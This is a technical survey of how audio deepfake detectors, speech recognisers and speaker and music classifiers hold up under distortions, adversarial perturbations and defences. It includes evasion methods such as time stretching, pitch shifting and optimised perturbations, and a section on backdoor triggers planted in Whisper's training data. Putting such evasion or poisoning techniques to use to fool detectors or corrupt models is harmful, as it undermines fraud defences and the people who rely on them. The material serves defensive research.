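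*BreathNet* (2026) is closer to CLAD's length loss in that it pulls genuine speech into a compact cluster and pushes fakes away from the centre. It also creates artificial examples by mixing the features of two fakes, to prepare the detector for unfamiliar synthesisers.

Other methods compare different views of the same recording. *SONAR* (2025) uses the agreement between low-frequency and high-frequency features as evidence of whether speech is genuine. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) analyses each recording at several resolutions and trains the network to give genuine speech similar representations at all of them. Neither method directly trains the network to ignore an edit, because the views it compares all come from the same version of the recording.

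A consistency loss is simpler than CLAD's contrastive loss because it pulls two copies of a recording together without pushing negatives away. If it were the only loss, a network could minimize it by giving every recording the same representation. The classification loss prevents this because the network has to separate the two classes.

Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Frequency Consistency Learning for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection*, tested such a loss on the processing used by calling apps: echo cancellation, noise suppression, automatic volume control and silence removal. They trained three detectors with the same pretrained front end on a mixture of clean and processed ASVspoof 2019 speech, with and without the loss. The table shows the EER after the full processing chain.

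| Back end | Mixed training alone | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 17.39% | 9.78% |
| Nes2Net | 15.58% | 11.08% |
| MultiConv | 14.76% | 11.76% |

Removing silence shifts the remaining speech in time, so the third second of the processed copy might correspond to the fourth second of the original. The first part of the loss therefore uses an attention mechanism to match similar moments before comparing them. The second part compares the overall pattern of relationships among the features. Leaving out either part raised the AASIST version's EER to between 10.5% and 11.0%, so each part alone gave most of the benefit.

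With the consistency loss, the detector handled both processed and clean speech. The AASIST version's EER on clean speech rose only from 0.52% to 0.55%. Training only on processed speech also worked fairly well after the full chain (11.84% EER), but it raised the EER on clean speech to 7.06%.

These are good results for ordinary calls. Xue and colleagues used different noise recordings and room effects for training and testing, but applied the same four processing modules in the same order in both. They did not test against an attacker who could look for a weakness in the detector.

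### A consistency loss against optimised filters

Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, tested each trained detector against an attacker who used its weights to optimise a new Malafide filter. The detectors were versions of the wav2vec 2.0 detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019 with RawBoost. Some were also trained on copies of the recordings passed through random filters, with or without a consistency loss equal to one minus the similarity between the original and its filtered copy.

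Without random filters, the attack gave an average EER of 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019. The next table shows the averages of five training runs with random filters of three strengths.

| Filter strength in training | Random filters alone | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The random filters helped at every strength. Adding the consistency loss made one version worse and two better. Averaged over the three strengths, the EER was 8.7% without it and 8.3% with it. Individual training runs typically differed by several points, so a difference this small is not evidence of a real improvement.

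On In-the-Wild, even the random filters gave almost no protection. The EER under attack was 37.2% for the standard detector and 36.7% for the one trained with random filters and the consistency loss. Alavi then replaced the random filters with eight that the training program kept updating to fool the current detector, much as in adversarial training. With the same consistency loss, these filters lowered the EER to 27.8%.

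In a first preregistered comparison, random filters did better than worst-case filters, but not reliably. The second used weaker filters and the attack on In-the-Wild. Over ten training runs, the EER was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 4.8 to 10.6 points. Searching for damaging filters therefore helped, whereas a consistency loss on random filters did not. However, the search also raised the EER on unattacked In-the-Wild recordings to 13.1%, from 11.0% for the standard detector.

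This is evidence against assuming that similar representations under random changes will protect a detector from changes an attacker chooses. It doesn't test CLAD directly, since CLAD also uses negative examples and a length loss, and trains on many kinds of edit.

Alavi also found that the choice of when to stop training could matter more than any of these losses. The usual rule is to keep the version of the network that does best on familiar synthesisers. The standard detector chosen this way had an EER of 47.4% under attack on a separate set of fakes from unfamiliar synthesisers. Choosing the version that did best on other unfamiliar synthesisers, tested partly under a short attack, meant stopping much earlier and lowered the EER to 18.3%. The detector trained on worst-case filters, chosen by this second rule, had an EER of 19.5% under attack and about twice the standard detector's error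 on unattacked speech.

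## Pretrained speech representations as a defence

The detectors in the consistency-loss experiments all had a self-supervised front end. Pretraining can use hundreds of thousands of hours of unlabelled speech from many rooms, microphones and languages, so a pretrained network might already be robust to distortions that no developer thought to list.

### Filling in masked speech

Two widely used networks, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, learn by filling in gaps. Convolutional layers turn the waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds. Training masks some of these vectors, and transformer layers, which can combine information from the whole recording, learn to predict what belongs in the gaps.

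For each masked stretch of audio, wav2vec 2.0 must pick the true vector from a set that includes wrong ones. Its loss has the same form as CLAD's contrastive loss, but it compares moments in a recording instead of altered copies. HuBERT first uses a clustering algorithm to sort short stretches of sound into groups, then trains the network to predict which group each masked stretch belongs to.

These tasks train the network to represent whatever the surrounding speech helps to predict, such as the next speech sound or the speaker's voice. The surroundings don't help predict the exact shape of random noise, so representing it does little to improve the network's predictions. A steady hum or a codec affects the gap and its surroundings alike, so the training does less to make the network ignore it. A third network, WavLM, is trained more directly to handle interference. Some of its training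 recordings have noise or a second voice mixed in, but the correct answers still come from the original speech.

None of these tasks directly rewards a network for keeping the traces of synthesis that a detector needs. The network may keep them along with other fine detail, or lose them by representing mainly words and voices.

### Which traces survive in the layers

The simplest way to build a detector is to freeze the pretrained network and train a small classifier on top. The network usually has 12 or 24 transformer layers, and each produces its own representation hₗ of the recording. The classifier often uses a weighted sum of them,

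z = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L,

where L is the number of layers and the weights α are positive or zero and add up to 1. Training on labelled speech sets the weights. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune the whole network, as Tak and colleagues did for the wav2vec 2.0 detector.

The layers a detector uses affect which fakes it can recognise. According to *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), early layers hold acoustic detail, including vocoder traces, while late layers hold linguistic content, where unnatural rhythm may show up. In *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, El Kheir, Samih and colleagues (2025) found the lower layers most useful across several languages and kinds of fake.

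Pretrained layers also preserve misleading cues, such as the silence at the start and end of a recording. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a separate classifier on each of the 12 layers of a frozen WavLM. When they trimmed this silence from the ASVspoof 2019 test recordings but not the training recordings, the equal error rate (EER) rose for every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points.

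They also found that adding zeros to a clip changes how this version of WavLM represents the speech itself, because its first layer rescales each feature using an average over the whole clip, including the zeros. Padding clips to a fixed length changed the fourth layer's features by an average of 31%. An attacker who appends digital silence may therefore alter much more of the representation than the silent part.

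### Pretraining task, data and robustness

Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) compared 20 frozen networks in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, using the same small classifier, trained on ASVspoof 2019. The next table shows the EER on the original test recordings and on a set with background chatter or very long reverberation. The wav2vec 2.0 detector uses XLS-R, the multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0.

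| Network | Pretraining task | Hours of speech | Original | Chatter or reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | Pick the masked vector | 436,000 | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Pick the masked vector | 60,000 | 7.7% | 30.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | Pick the masked vector | 960 | 4.7% | 32.9% |
| HuBERT Base | Predict the masked group | 960 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| DeCoAR 2.0 | Reconstruct the masked sound | 960 | 7.6% | 22.1% |
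| Mockingjay | Reconstruct the masked sound | 960 | 13.8% | 59.3% |

Ali and colleagues conclude that networks trained to reconstruct sound degrade sharply, while those trained to pick or predict the right answer are resilient. The best and worst networks fit this pattern, but most of the best were also larger and had more training data. Among the four networks trained on 960 hours of speech, DeCoAR 2.0 did better on the degraded recordings than wav2vec 2.0 Base. The amount and variety of speech may matter more than the training task, since XLS-R and wav2vec 2.0 Large share the same task and are nearly the same size. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

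### Different cues from the same front end

Detectors with the same front end can rely on different evidence. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned WavLM with three different classifiers on ASVspoof 5, using RawBoost, noise, filters and other augmentation. Their equal error rates were similar, between 4.0% and 5.3%. When the researchers replaced most of the representation of silent moments with the average for genuine silence, the AASIST version accepted 99.99% of fakes at its original threshold. The SLS version accepted 47%, and the CA-MHFA version, which concentrates on individual speech sounds, accepted 5.5%.

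All three still shared some weaknesses. Heavy compression made them reject genuine speech. A dynamic range compressor, a common studio effect that lowers loud peaks and raises quiet passages, roughly doubled the share of genuine speech they rejected, to between 8.4% and 11.9%.

In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) argue that the front end determines which frequencies a detector relies on. They tested detectors on fake speech mixed with real background sounds. For a detector built on XLS-R, removing everything below 0.8 kHz did the most damage, raising its equal error rate from 21.2% to 32.5%. For a detector built on Whisper, a network trained to transcribe speech, removing the range above 7.2 kHz did the most damage. But two other detectors with Whisper encoders did slightly better without that range, so the front end alone does not determine which frequencies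 a detector relies on.

### Ten detectors under 18 corruptions

*Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of pretrained and conventional detectors, with five of each. The pretrained detectors used wav2vec 2.0, Wav2Vec2-BERT, HuBERT, Whisper and CLAP, a model trained to match sounds with written descriptions. The conventional ones were AASIST, RawNet2, RawGAT-ST and two that take spectral features as input. On unaltered test recordings, RawNet2 had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.8% and the other nine detectors were below 1.3%.

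The researchers then applied 18 corruptions at a range of strengths: three kinds of added sound, eight edits such as pitch shifting and echo, and seven kinds of compression or coarser rounding. They concentrated on settings that scored at least 3 on ViSQOL, an automatic estimate of perceived quality that runs from 1 to 5. This excluded edits that fool a detector only by ruining the recording.

Most detectors handled noise well, and the pretrained ones usually did best when it was loud. Wav2Vec2-BERT was the most robust overall, even with noise only 5 dB below the speech. Time stretching and pitch shifting badly affected most detectors, including pretrained ones. Neural codecs were especially damaging, although the compressed speech still sounded good.

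Conventional detectors sometimes did better. A mild echo with a delay of 0.1 seconds lowered the accuracy of the wav2vec 2.0 version to 55.8%, close to guessing, and HuBERT's to 82.3%, while AASIST and RawGAT-ST held up well. Those two also resisted high-pass filtering, which at strong settings badly affected wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. Even Wav2Vec2-BERT did worse than AASIST on autotuned speech. However, smoothing the waveform hurt AASIST more than it hurt Wav2Vec2-BERT or HuBERT.

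Time stretching also worked against a commercial detector, ElevenLabs' tool for recognising speech from its own synthesiser. At every strength tested, some stretched clips went undetected. Most other corruptions failed or worked only when they noticeably degraded the sound. The test used ten clips per setting.

All the detector comparisons used WaveFake, in which the genuine recordings come from one speaker and the fakes are the same recordings passed through six vocoders. This isolates the effect of each corruption, but the ranking could differ for other voices and synthesisers. The researchers also averaged over fixed settings instead of choosing the worst one for each detector. An attacker facing the wav2vec 2.0 version could add a short echo, and the detector's robustness to other corruptions wouldn't help.

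### Model size and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of Whisper, from tiny to large, in the same way to test whether larger models are more robust. Average accuracy under noise, edits and compression rose with model size, but the gains shrank among the largest models. Larger models also need more computation, which matters for a service that has to check live calls.

Larger pretrained networks don't always perform better. Ali and colleagues report that large networks consistently beat their smaller versions, but in their results wav2vec 2.0 Large had a slightly higher equal error rate (EER) than Base, even though it has more than three times as many parameters. Averaged over eight test sets, the EER was 28.6% for Large and 28.4% for Base.

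Augmentation still improved the best pretrained detector. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Wav2Vec2-BERT on four hard distortions: pitch shifting, time stretching, Opus compression and EnCodec. Accuracy rose most on compressed speech and also rose on pitch-shifted and time-stretched speech. Accuracy also became more consistent under noise, which was not among the four. The largest gains were in the categories that the training covered, although the researchers describe the result as robustness to unseen corruptions. Training on EnCodec may help with other neural codecs because they leave similar traces, which would fit Mintun and colleagues' similarity account.

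### Speech enhancement before detection

Another defence is to clean a recording before the detector analyses it. Li and colleagues ran the corrupted recordings through Adobe Podcast Enhance, a commercial tool that removes noise and improves the sound. Accuracy rose clearly for noisy and MP3-compressed speech, and more modestly for the other corruptions.

Enhancement can add traces that look like synthesis, as it did in the *AUDDT* tests. A service that enhances every recording would therefore need to train its detector on enhanced versions of both real and synthetic speech.

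Cleaning can also erase traces of synthesis. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* describes a defence designed to limit this loss while countering optimised perturbations. A diffusion model adds a little noise to the recording's spectrogram and then removes it. If this light cleaning sharply lowers the detector's "genuine" score, the system cleans the recording more strongly. Otherwise it leaves the recording unchanged. Applying the stronger cleaning to every recording made detection worse.

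On AASIST, the defence reduced the sum of the equal error rates on unaltered and attacked recordings from 53.8% to 5.6%. When the attacker took the defence into account, the sum was 25.0%, which was worse than the 20.0% achieved by simply rounding the samples more coarsely. The adaptive test used only 120 fakes and 20 search steps, so a longer attack might raise the sum further.

Attackers can also target the enhancement model. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports inaudible perturbations that made four denoising models produce unintelligible speech. Enhancement can also strengthen the evidence of spoofing instead of removing it. *Amplifying Artifacts with Speech Enhancement in Voice Anti-spoofing* (2025) describes a system that extracts what the enhancement model treats as noise, amplifies it and adds it back before detection.

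### Optimised perturbations against pretrained networks

Many detectors share a few public front ends, so an attacker may have most of a detector's network even if its classifier is secret. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, showed that this can be enough. They searched for a small perturbation δ that maximised

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖,

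where z is the plain average of all the layers. The attack needed no knowledge of the classifier or even of its task.

The researchers tested this on nine speech tasks, with 100 recordings in each of three trials. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on wav2vec 2.0 for four of the tasks. Every classifier was 100% accurate on the unaltered recordings.

| Task | Perturbation from wav2vec 2.0 | Perturbation from HuBERT | Gaussian noise of similar strength |
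|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising command words | 65.7% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Recognising what a command asks for | 55.7% | 88.3% | 93.7% |
| Identifying the speaker | 81.3% | 87.7% | 97.7% |
| Recognising emotion | 79.3% | 87.3% | 95.7% |

In a speech recognition test, the optimised perturbation moved the representation by 81% of its length on average, compared with 30% for Gaussian noise. The network had learned to ignore much of the noise but not perturbations in the direction an attacker would choose. Five listeners asked which of two recordings matched a reference were right 58.9% of the time, so the perturbations were hard to hear but perhaps not inaudible.

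More recent attacks on such networks also work. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports attacks that raised the word error rate of a HuBERT speech recogniser from about 2% to between 12.7% and 27.2%. Pretraining may even make some attacks easier. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found that pretraining was the main reason perturbations computed on one speech recogniser also fooled others.

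However, the Malafide results of Panariello and colleagues suggest that a pretrained front end can make an attack harder when the fake also has to pass a speaker check.

### Stabilising every layer before the task is known

Adversarial training can make a pretrained network more robust, but repeating it for every new task takes a lot of computation. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) instead train the front end once, on 100 hours of unlabelled speech, before anyone has chosen a task.

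Let dₗ be the average squared change that a perturbation causes in layer l, divided by that layer's typical squared size. The method combines the layers in a smooth version of the maximum,

S = (1/β) log[(1/L) Σ exp(βdₗ)],

with β set to 30, so the least stable layers count most. For each recording, a ten-step search finds a perturbation δ that makes S large. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to solve

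min over θ of E[max over δ of S + 0.2·D],

where D measures how far the network's representation of the unaltered recording has drifted from the original network's. Without D, the network could make S small by giving all recordings nearly the same representation.

All layers have to be stable because the future classifier will learn its own layer weights α. Since the weights add up to 1, the combined representation z cannot move further than the layer that moves most. If only the last layer is stable, a classifier that relies on earlier layers does not have this protection.

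After training the front end, the researchers freeze it and train a classifier on unaltered recordings. A second stage moves the decision boundary further from those recordings. If a perturbation moves z by less than z's distance to the boundary, the classifier's decision cannot change.

They tested wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on the four tasks in the previous table. They used four kinds of attack on each recording, all with full access to the defended system, and counted the recording as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all four. The perturbations had to be at least 30 dB quieter than the speech. The next table gives the accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 on unaltered and attacked recordings.

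| Training | Command words | Command meaning | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original front end | 95.2 / 5.5 | 94.1 / 2.7 | 87.6 / 0.5 | 67.5 / 0.8 |
| Last layer stabilised | 92.5 / 38.2 | 91.2 / 36.1 | 84.1 / 15.6 | 64.8 / 9.8 |
| All layers stabilised | 93.7 / 62.2 | 92.8 / 61.0 | 84.4 / 34.8 | 65.2 / 26.5 |
| All layers, boundary moved | 92.3 / 67.4 | 91.6 / 66.7 | 83.6 / 37.7 | 64.0 / 29.6 |
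| Full adversarial training per task | 91.0 / 82.9 | 90.8 / 77.5 | 82.1 / 53.0 | 62.6 / 38.7 |

The original front ends offered almost no protection, with accuracy under attack between 0.5% and 7.5% across all three networks and four tasks. Stabilising all the layers raised accuracy under attack by an average of 46.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by 2.1 points. This gain was 21.7 points larger than the gain from stabilising only the last layer. Moving the boundary added another 4.0 points under attack and lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by 1.1 points.

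Making representations stable is not enough. When Mousavi and colleagues left out D, perturbations moved the representation even less, but accuracy under attack fell by 30.3 points because the network had lost useful information.

Full adversarial training for each task was still more robust, averaging 63.0% under attack compared with 50.4%. But it took 10.7 hours on a graphics processor for every task. The shared method took 18.9 hours once, plus 0.37 hours per task, so it takes less time in total for two or more tasks.

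None of the four tasks was deepfake detection, which may be harder to protect in this way. Words, voices and emotions are usually obvious to a listener, whereas traces of synthesis can be as faint as the perturbations that the network learns to ignore. Keeping the representations of unaltered recordings close to the original ones should help, but only a test on fake speech can show whether enough of the traces remain. The limit on the size of the perturbation also excludes most ordinary edits. At 30 dB, the perturbation's root-mean-square amplitude can be at most about 3% of the recording's, while halving the volume is a change of 50%.

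### Pretraining together with augmentation

Pretraining gives a detector better features, but it doesn't teach the detector which differences separate genuine speech from fakes. In the DeePen experiments, the wav2vec 2.0 detector rejected nearly all high-pass filtered genuine speech until it was trained with augmentation. Labelled examples of a distortion can therefore correct errors that remain after pretraining on hundreds of thousands of hours of unlabelled speech.

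The replayed fakes in ReplayDF and the poor results of the RADAR baseline show that combining pretrained representations with augmentation still leaves gaps. If the front end is frozen, augmentation can only teach the classifier to use the available features differently. Fine-tuning the front end can make it preserve traces that it would otherwise discard, provided they are still in the recording. Neither approach searches for the worst perturbation, so a detector that has to withstand one still needs adversarial training or another defence built for that purpose.

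## Speech recognition, speaker recognition and other signals

Spoken words are far easier to hear than traces of synthesis, so a speech recogniser trained on noisy speech seems a likely example of augmentation protecting against deliberate manipulation.

### Noise training in speech recognition

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) tested whether training on common distortions protects speech recognisers against deliberate manipulation. They trained each of four recognisers in three ways: without augmentation, with small changes in speed, and with speed changes, background noise and reverberation together. Acting as an attacker with full access to the recogniser, they then computed 300 perturbations against each version. They counted a perturbation as successful only if the recogniser transcribed exactly the sentence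 they had chosen.

The table compares the versions trained without augmentation to those trained with all three kinds. The word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. The last column shows how much louder the average perturbation was, relative to the speech, against the augmented version than against the version without augmentation.

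| Recogniser | Word error rate in noise, before and after | Attack success, before and after | Increase in perturbation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% / 5.1% | 100% / 100% | 0.0 dB |
| First sequence-to-sequence model | 19.5% / 11.5% | 88.3% / 74.0% | 3.3 dB |
| Second sequence-to-sequence model | 21.1% / 14.4% | 98.3% / 96.0% | 4.3 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% / 18.9% | 100% / 100% | 1.4 dB |

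The two recognisers that improved most in noise also improved most under attack. This fits Ford and colleagues' argument that errors in noise and errors under optimised perturbations come from the same boundary. The gains under attack were small, as expected from their formula. Even the largest, 4.3 dB, meant the attacker needed only about 1.6 times the amplitude.

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves robustness to attacks and should be standard practice. It is good practice for noisy rooms and never did serious harm in their tests, but an attack that still succeeds at least 74% of the time remains a serious threat.

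When wav2vec 2.0 was trained with speed changes alone, the perturbations against it had to be 5.8 dB louder, a bigger gain than any in the table, but adding noise and reverberation to the training removed that gain entirely. Because there was only one model for each combination, the smaller effects of augmentation may be no larger than the differences between training runs.

### Whisper in random and optimised noise

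Varied training data can also make a recogniser robust to noise. OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech without any augmentation. Olivier and Raj (2022) compared Whisper with a conventional recogniser trained on audiobooks in *There is more than one kind of robustness*.

With white noise as loud as the speech, the conventional recogniser had a word error rate of 89.1%, while a Whisper model of similar size had 52.0%. With optimised perturbations 35 dB quieter than the speech, their error rates were almost equal, at 75.9% and 75.4%. The largest Whisper model did better in both tests, but its error rate was higher under the quiet perturbations (45.3%) than in the loud noise (32.6%).

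These figures don't measure the effect of augmentation, since Whisper was trained without it. They show that the gap between random and optimised noise remains when the robustness comes from real recordings instead of artificial distortions.

Whisper's tolerance of noise makes it a natural candidate for randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input. Olivier and Raj tried this on one of the smaller Whisper models. Moderate noise lowered the word error rate under attack from 90.3% to 35.6% but raised it on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. With louder noise, both error rates were higher, at 37.6% under attack and 18.9% on unaltered speech.

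In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) compared random and optimised noise under the same limit, which allowed each sample to change by at most 0.1% of the recording's peak. Random noise left the word error rate of a small Whisper model at 5.2%, about the same as without noise, while optimised noise raised it to 38.5%. With random noise 20 times larger, the error rate was still only 6.1%.

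### Neural codecs as a filter

Prescott and colleagues then passed the attacked recordings through neural codecs before recognition. These codecs encode each short stretch of sound as entries from a series of codebooks, each adding detail that the previous ones left out. Using few codebooks removes much of the perturbation but also damages the speech, while using many preserves both.

Middle settings worked best against an attacker who did not account for the codec. At about 4.5 kilobits per second, three neural codecs lowered Whisper's word error rate from 38.5% to between 8.9% and 11.1%. MP3 and Opus at similarly low rates lowered it only to about 19%. A wav2vec 2.0 recogniser had a word error rate of only 10.1% under attack. MP3 and Opus raised that to about 17%, doing more harm than the attack itself.

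The advantage of the middle settings largely disappeared when the attack properly accounted for how the codec chooses its entries. A cruder kind of adaptive attack, which researchers often use to test such defences, had overstated the codecs' robustness. An operator who chose the number of codebooks from the first test would therefore gain little against a well-prepared attacker.

### Adversarial training for speech recognition

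Many organisations fine-tune a public speech recogniser on their own data and keep the resulting model private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) show in *TransferBreaker* that this secrecy offers little protection. They tested four public models fine-tuned on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations at least 27 dB quieter than the speech, computed using only the public versions, raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%.

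Their defence lowered the rate under attack to 27.8%. It relies mainly on a form of adversarial training that computes perturbations on the fixed public model instead of the model being trained. This worked better than standard adversarial training against attacks from the public model. The researchers argue that a recogniser has too many ways to fail for training to cover them all, since it may produce hundreds of word fragments in a row, each chosen from a vocabulary of more than 50,000. Focusing on the perturbations that an attacker using the public model would find makes the task easier.

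The defence also penalises the distance between the model's representation of a perturbed recording and the public model's representation of the original. This penalty resembles a consistency loss, except that the perturbed recordings come from a search rather than random sampling.

With this narrower target, the two parts gave limited protection against an attacker who knew the defence and trained a substitute model in the same way. The researchers therefore added perturbations computed from both models' gradients. This substantially improved protection against the informed attacker but lost some protection against the simpler one.

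Adversarial training can also fail when the attacker changes the sound in a way that training did not cover. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the features that a pretrained network computes from speech and used a vocoder to turn them back into sound. Four adversarially trained versions of Whisper had word error rates below 40%, and mostly below 20%, against five kinds of waveform perturbation. Against the vocoder-based changes, their error rates were around 70%, almost as high as without adversarial training.

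The comparison is not perfectly fair to the defences, because the attack limits the change in the features, not in the waveform. Part of the damage may therefore come from a larger change to the sound. But a defence that covers only small additions to the waveform still leaves out changes that a listener might accept.

### A trigger planted in the training data

An attacker who can contribute training data may also plant a backdoor by adding a short, quiet sound to certain words and changing those words in the transcripts. The trained recogniser works normally except when the audio contains that sound, and then it writes the attacker's chosen word.

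Augmentation might break the link, because it distorts the planted sound along with everything else. *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *TransferBreaker*, tested this by fine-tuning two sizes of Whisper on Lithuanian speech with triggers planted in 10% of the recordings. Each training recording received one or two random distortions, such as noise, reverberation, speed changes or missing frequency bands.

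| Model | Backdoor success without augmentation | With augmentation | Word error rate on ordinary speech without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Small | 92.5% | 89.0% | 30.3% | 34.6% |
| Whisper Medium | 86.8% | 84.3% | 24.6% | 25.2% |

The distortions varied between recordings, but the trigger stayed the same and always came with the same word, so it remained a reliable cue. To break the link between the trigger and the word, as Müller and Debus did with the watermark, the developers would have to know the trigger and add it to words with correct transcripts.

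Defences designed for backdoors worked better but made the recogniser less accurate. On average across four methods, four models and two languages, they lowered the attack's success rate from 89.3% to 29.1% and raised the word error rate on ordinary speech from 21.5% to 45.0%.

Compressing the incoming audio did far less harm to ordinary recognition. For Whisper Small in English, strong MP3 compression left it almost unchanged and lowered the attack's success rate from 90.8% to 61.1%. The trigger in that test was plain noise, and the researchers expect that an attacker could design one that survives compression better.

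### Speaker recognition and random feature compression

Unlike speech recognition, speaker recognition has to ignore the words and identify the voice. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared 22 ways of transforming a recording before recognition, including added noise, smoothing, filters and codecs. Some seemed strong against attackers who did not know about them. Adding random noise raised one system's accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack from 0% to 81.2%, though accuracy on unaltered speech fell from 99.8% to 89.2%. But most of the transformations became ineffective once the attacker took them into account.

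The researchers then combined adversarial training with several transformations in a network that identifies 251 speakers. One of these transformations, feature compression, was their own invention. It divides the recording into short frames, computes a set of features for each, groups similar frames with a clustering algorithm and replaces each group with its average. The clustering starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result differs slightly each time. The next table shows accuracy under attacks designed to account for the defence.

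| Training | Unaltered | 100-step gradient attack | Attack using scores only | Signal-processing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 95.7% | 53.8% | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with median smoothing | 92.8% | 44.1% | 76.4% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, with added noise | 95.6% | 59.2% | 94.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial, with feature compression | 97.8% | 85.5% | 98.1% | 39.9% |

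Adversarial training made a large difference against the first two attacks but none against the third, which alters the recording by signal processing and needs only the system's final decision. Including this third attack in the training did not produce promising results. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that training image classifiers against small perturbations gave little protection against rotations.

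Only the two random transformations helped against the attack. Chen and colleagues explain that the randomness makes the system's decisions inconsistent, which misleads an attacker who relies on them. If so, part of the protection comes from disrupting the attacker's search, and an attacker who repeats each query and takes the majority answer might succeed more often.

They attribute the success of feature compression to the variety it adds during training, much as augmentation does. No version in the table was trained on everyday distortions alone, so the results do not show how much that variety would help without the adversarial search. The advantage also shrank when the attack used stronger settings. Feature compression then improved accuracy over adversarial training alone by about 14%, compared with 32 points in the table, although the attack took about 100 times as much computation.

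An alternative is to train a network to remove the perturbation. In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that methods without knowledge of the attack, including denoisers trained on ordinary noise, weakened its effect but could not restore the original speech. Training on pairs of original and attacked recordings removed much of the perturbation when a single network had generated all the perturbations, but hardly reduced those optimised separately for each recording. Nearly complete removal required training the attacking and removing networks together, which a real attacker would not agree to.

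### Bird recordings from unfamiliar places

In speaker recognition, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by more than three points. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found a gain instead in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. They trained networks on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on recordings from microphones left running in the field, where several species may call at once.

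The ordinary and adversarial versions used the same augmentations, so any difference between them was in addition to the effect of augmentation. Training on perturbations that raised the classification loss improved average precision across species on unmanipulated recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 0.40 to about 0.44. Training on perturbations that changed the representation as much as possible improved average precision by up to 7.9%.

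Robustness to attacks improved as well. On a measure of how much performance survives a perturbation, one network's score rose from 0.74 to 0.89.

The results probably differ because the bird networks were tested on recordings very unlike those they were trained on. A network that relies on fine details of its training recordings can do well on similar recordings and badly on different ones, and adversarial training discourages such reliance. But the method also perturbed the network's weights during training, which can by itself improve performance on new data. The ordinary version had neither kind of perturbation, so some of the improvement may have come from perturbing the weights rather than the inputs.

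### Pitch and speed changes in AI-generated music

Users of social networks already change the pitch or speed of songs to get past copyright filters, and *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025) predicts that some will do the same to evade detectors of AI-generated music. Its tests included pitch shifts of up to two semitones, time stretching of up to 20%, added noise and low-bitrate compression. Pitch shifts, noise and compression all reduced detection drastically.

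*MUSEBENCH* (2026) reports how often the streaming company Deezer's detector missed AI-generated tracks. The miss rate was 7.7% to 12.3% across three kinds of compression and 19.6% after added noise. It was 93.6% after pitch or time changes, much higher than the 26.4% after the benchmark's adversarial perturbations.

The detector relies on regularly spaced peaks that a music generator leaves in the spectrum, and changing the pitch moves those peaks. Pitch shifting and time stretching were also among the hardest edits for the speech detectors in DeePen, even after the detectors were trained on both.

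For this type of cue, developers can build in the protection instead of hoping that the network learns it from examples. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, use the fact that playing a track s times as fast multiplies every frequency f by s. On a logarithmic scale, this becomes

log(s·f) = log f + log s,

so the whole pattern of peaks slides by the same distance. Speeding a track up by 10%, for example, moves every peak up by about 1.65 semitones. The detector slides one learned filter w along the logarithmic spectrum S and keeps the best match,

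score = max over k of Σⱼ w[j]·S[j + k].

The maximum stays the same wherever the pattern lies, unless peaks move outside the measured range. The position of the best match also gives an estimate of the speed change.

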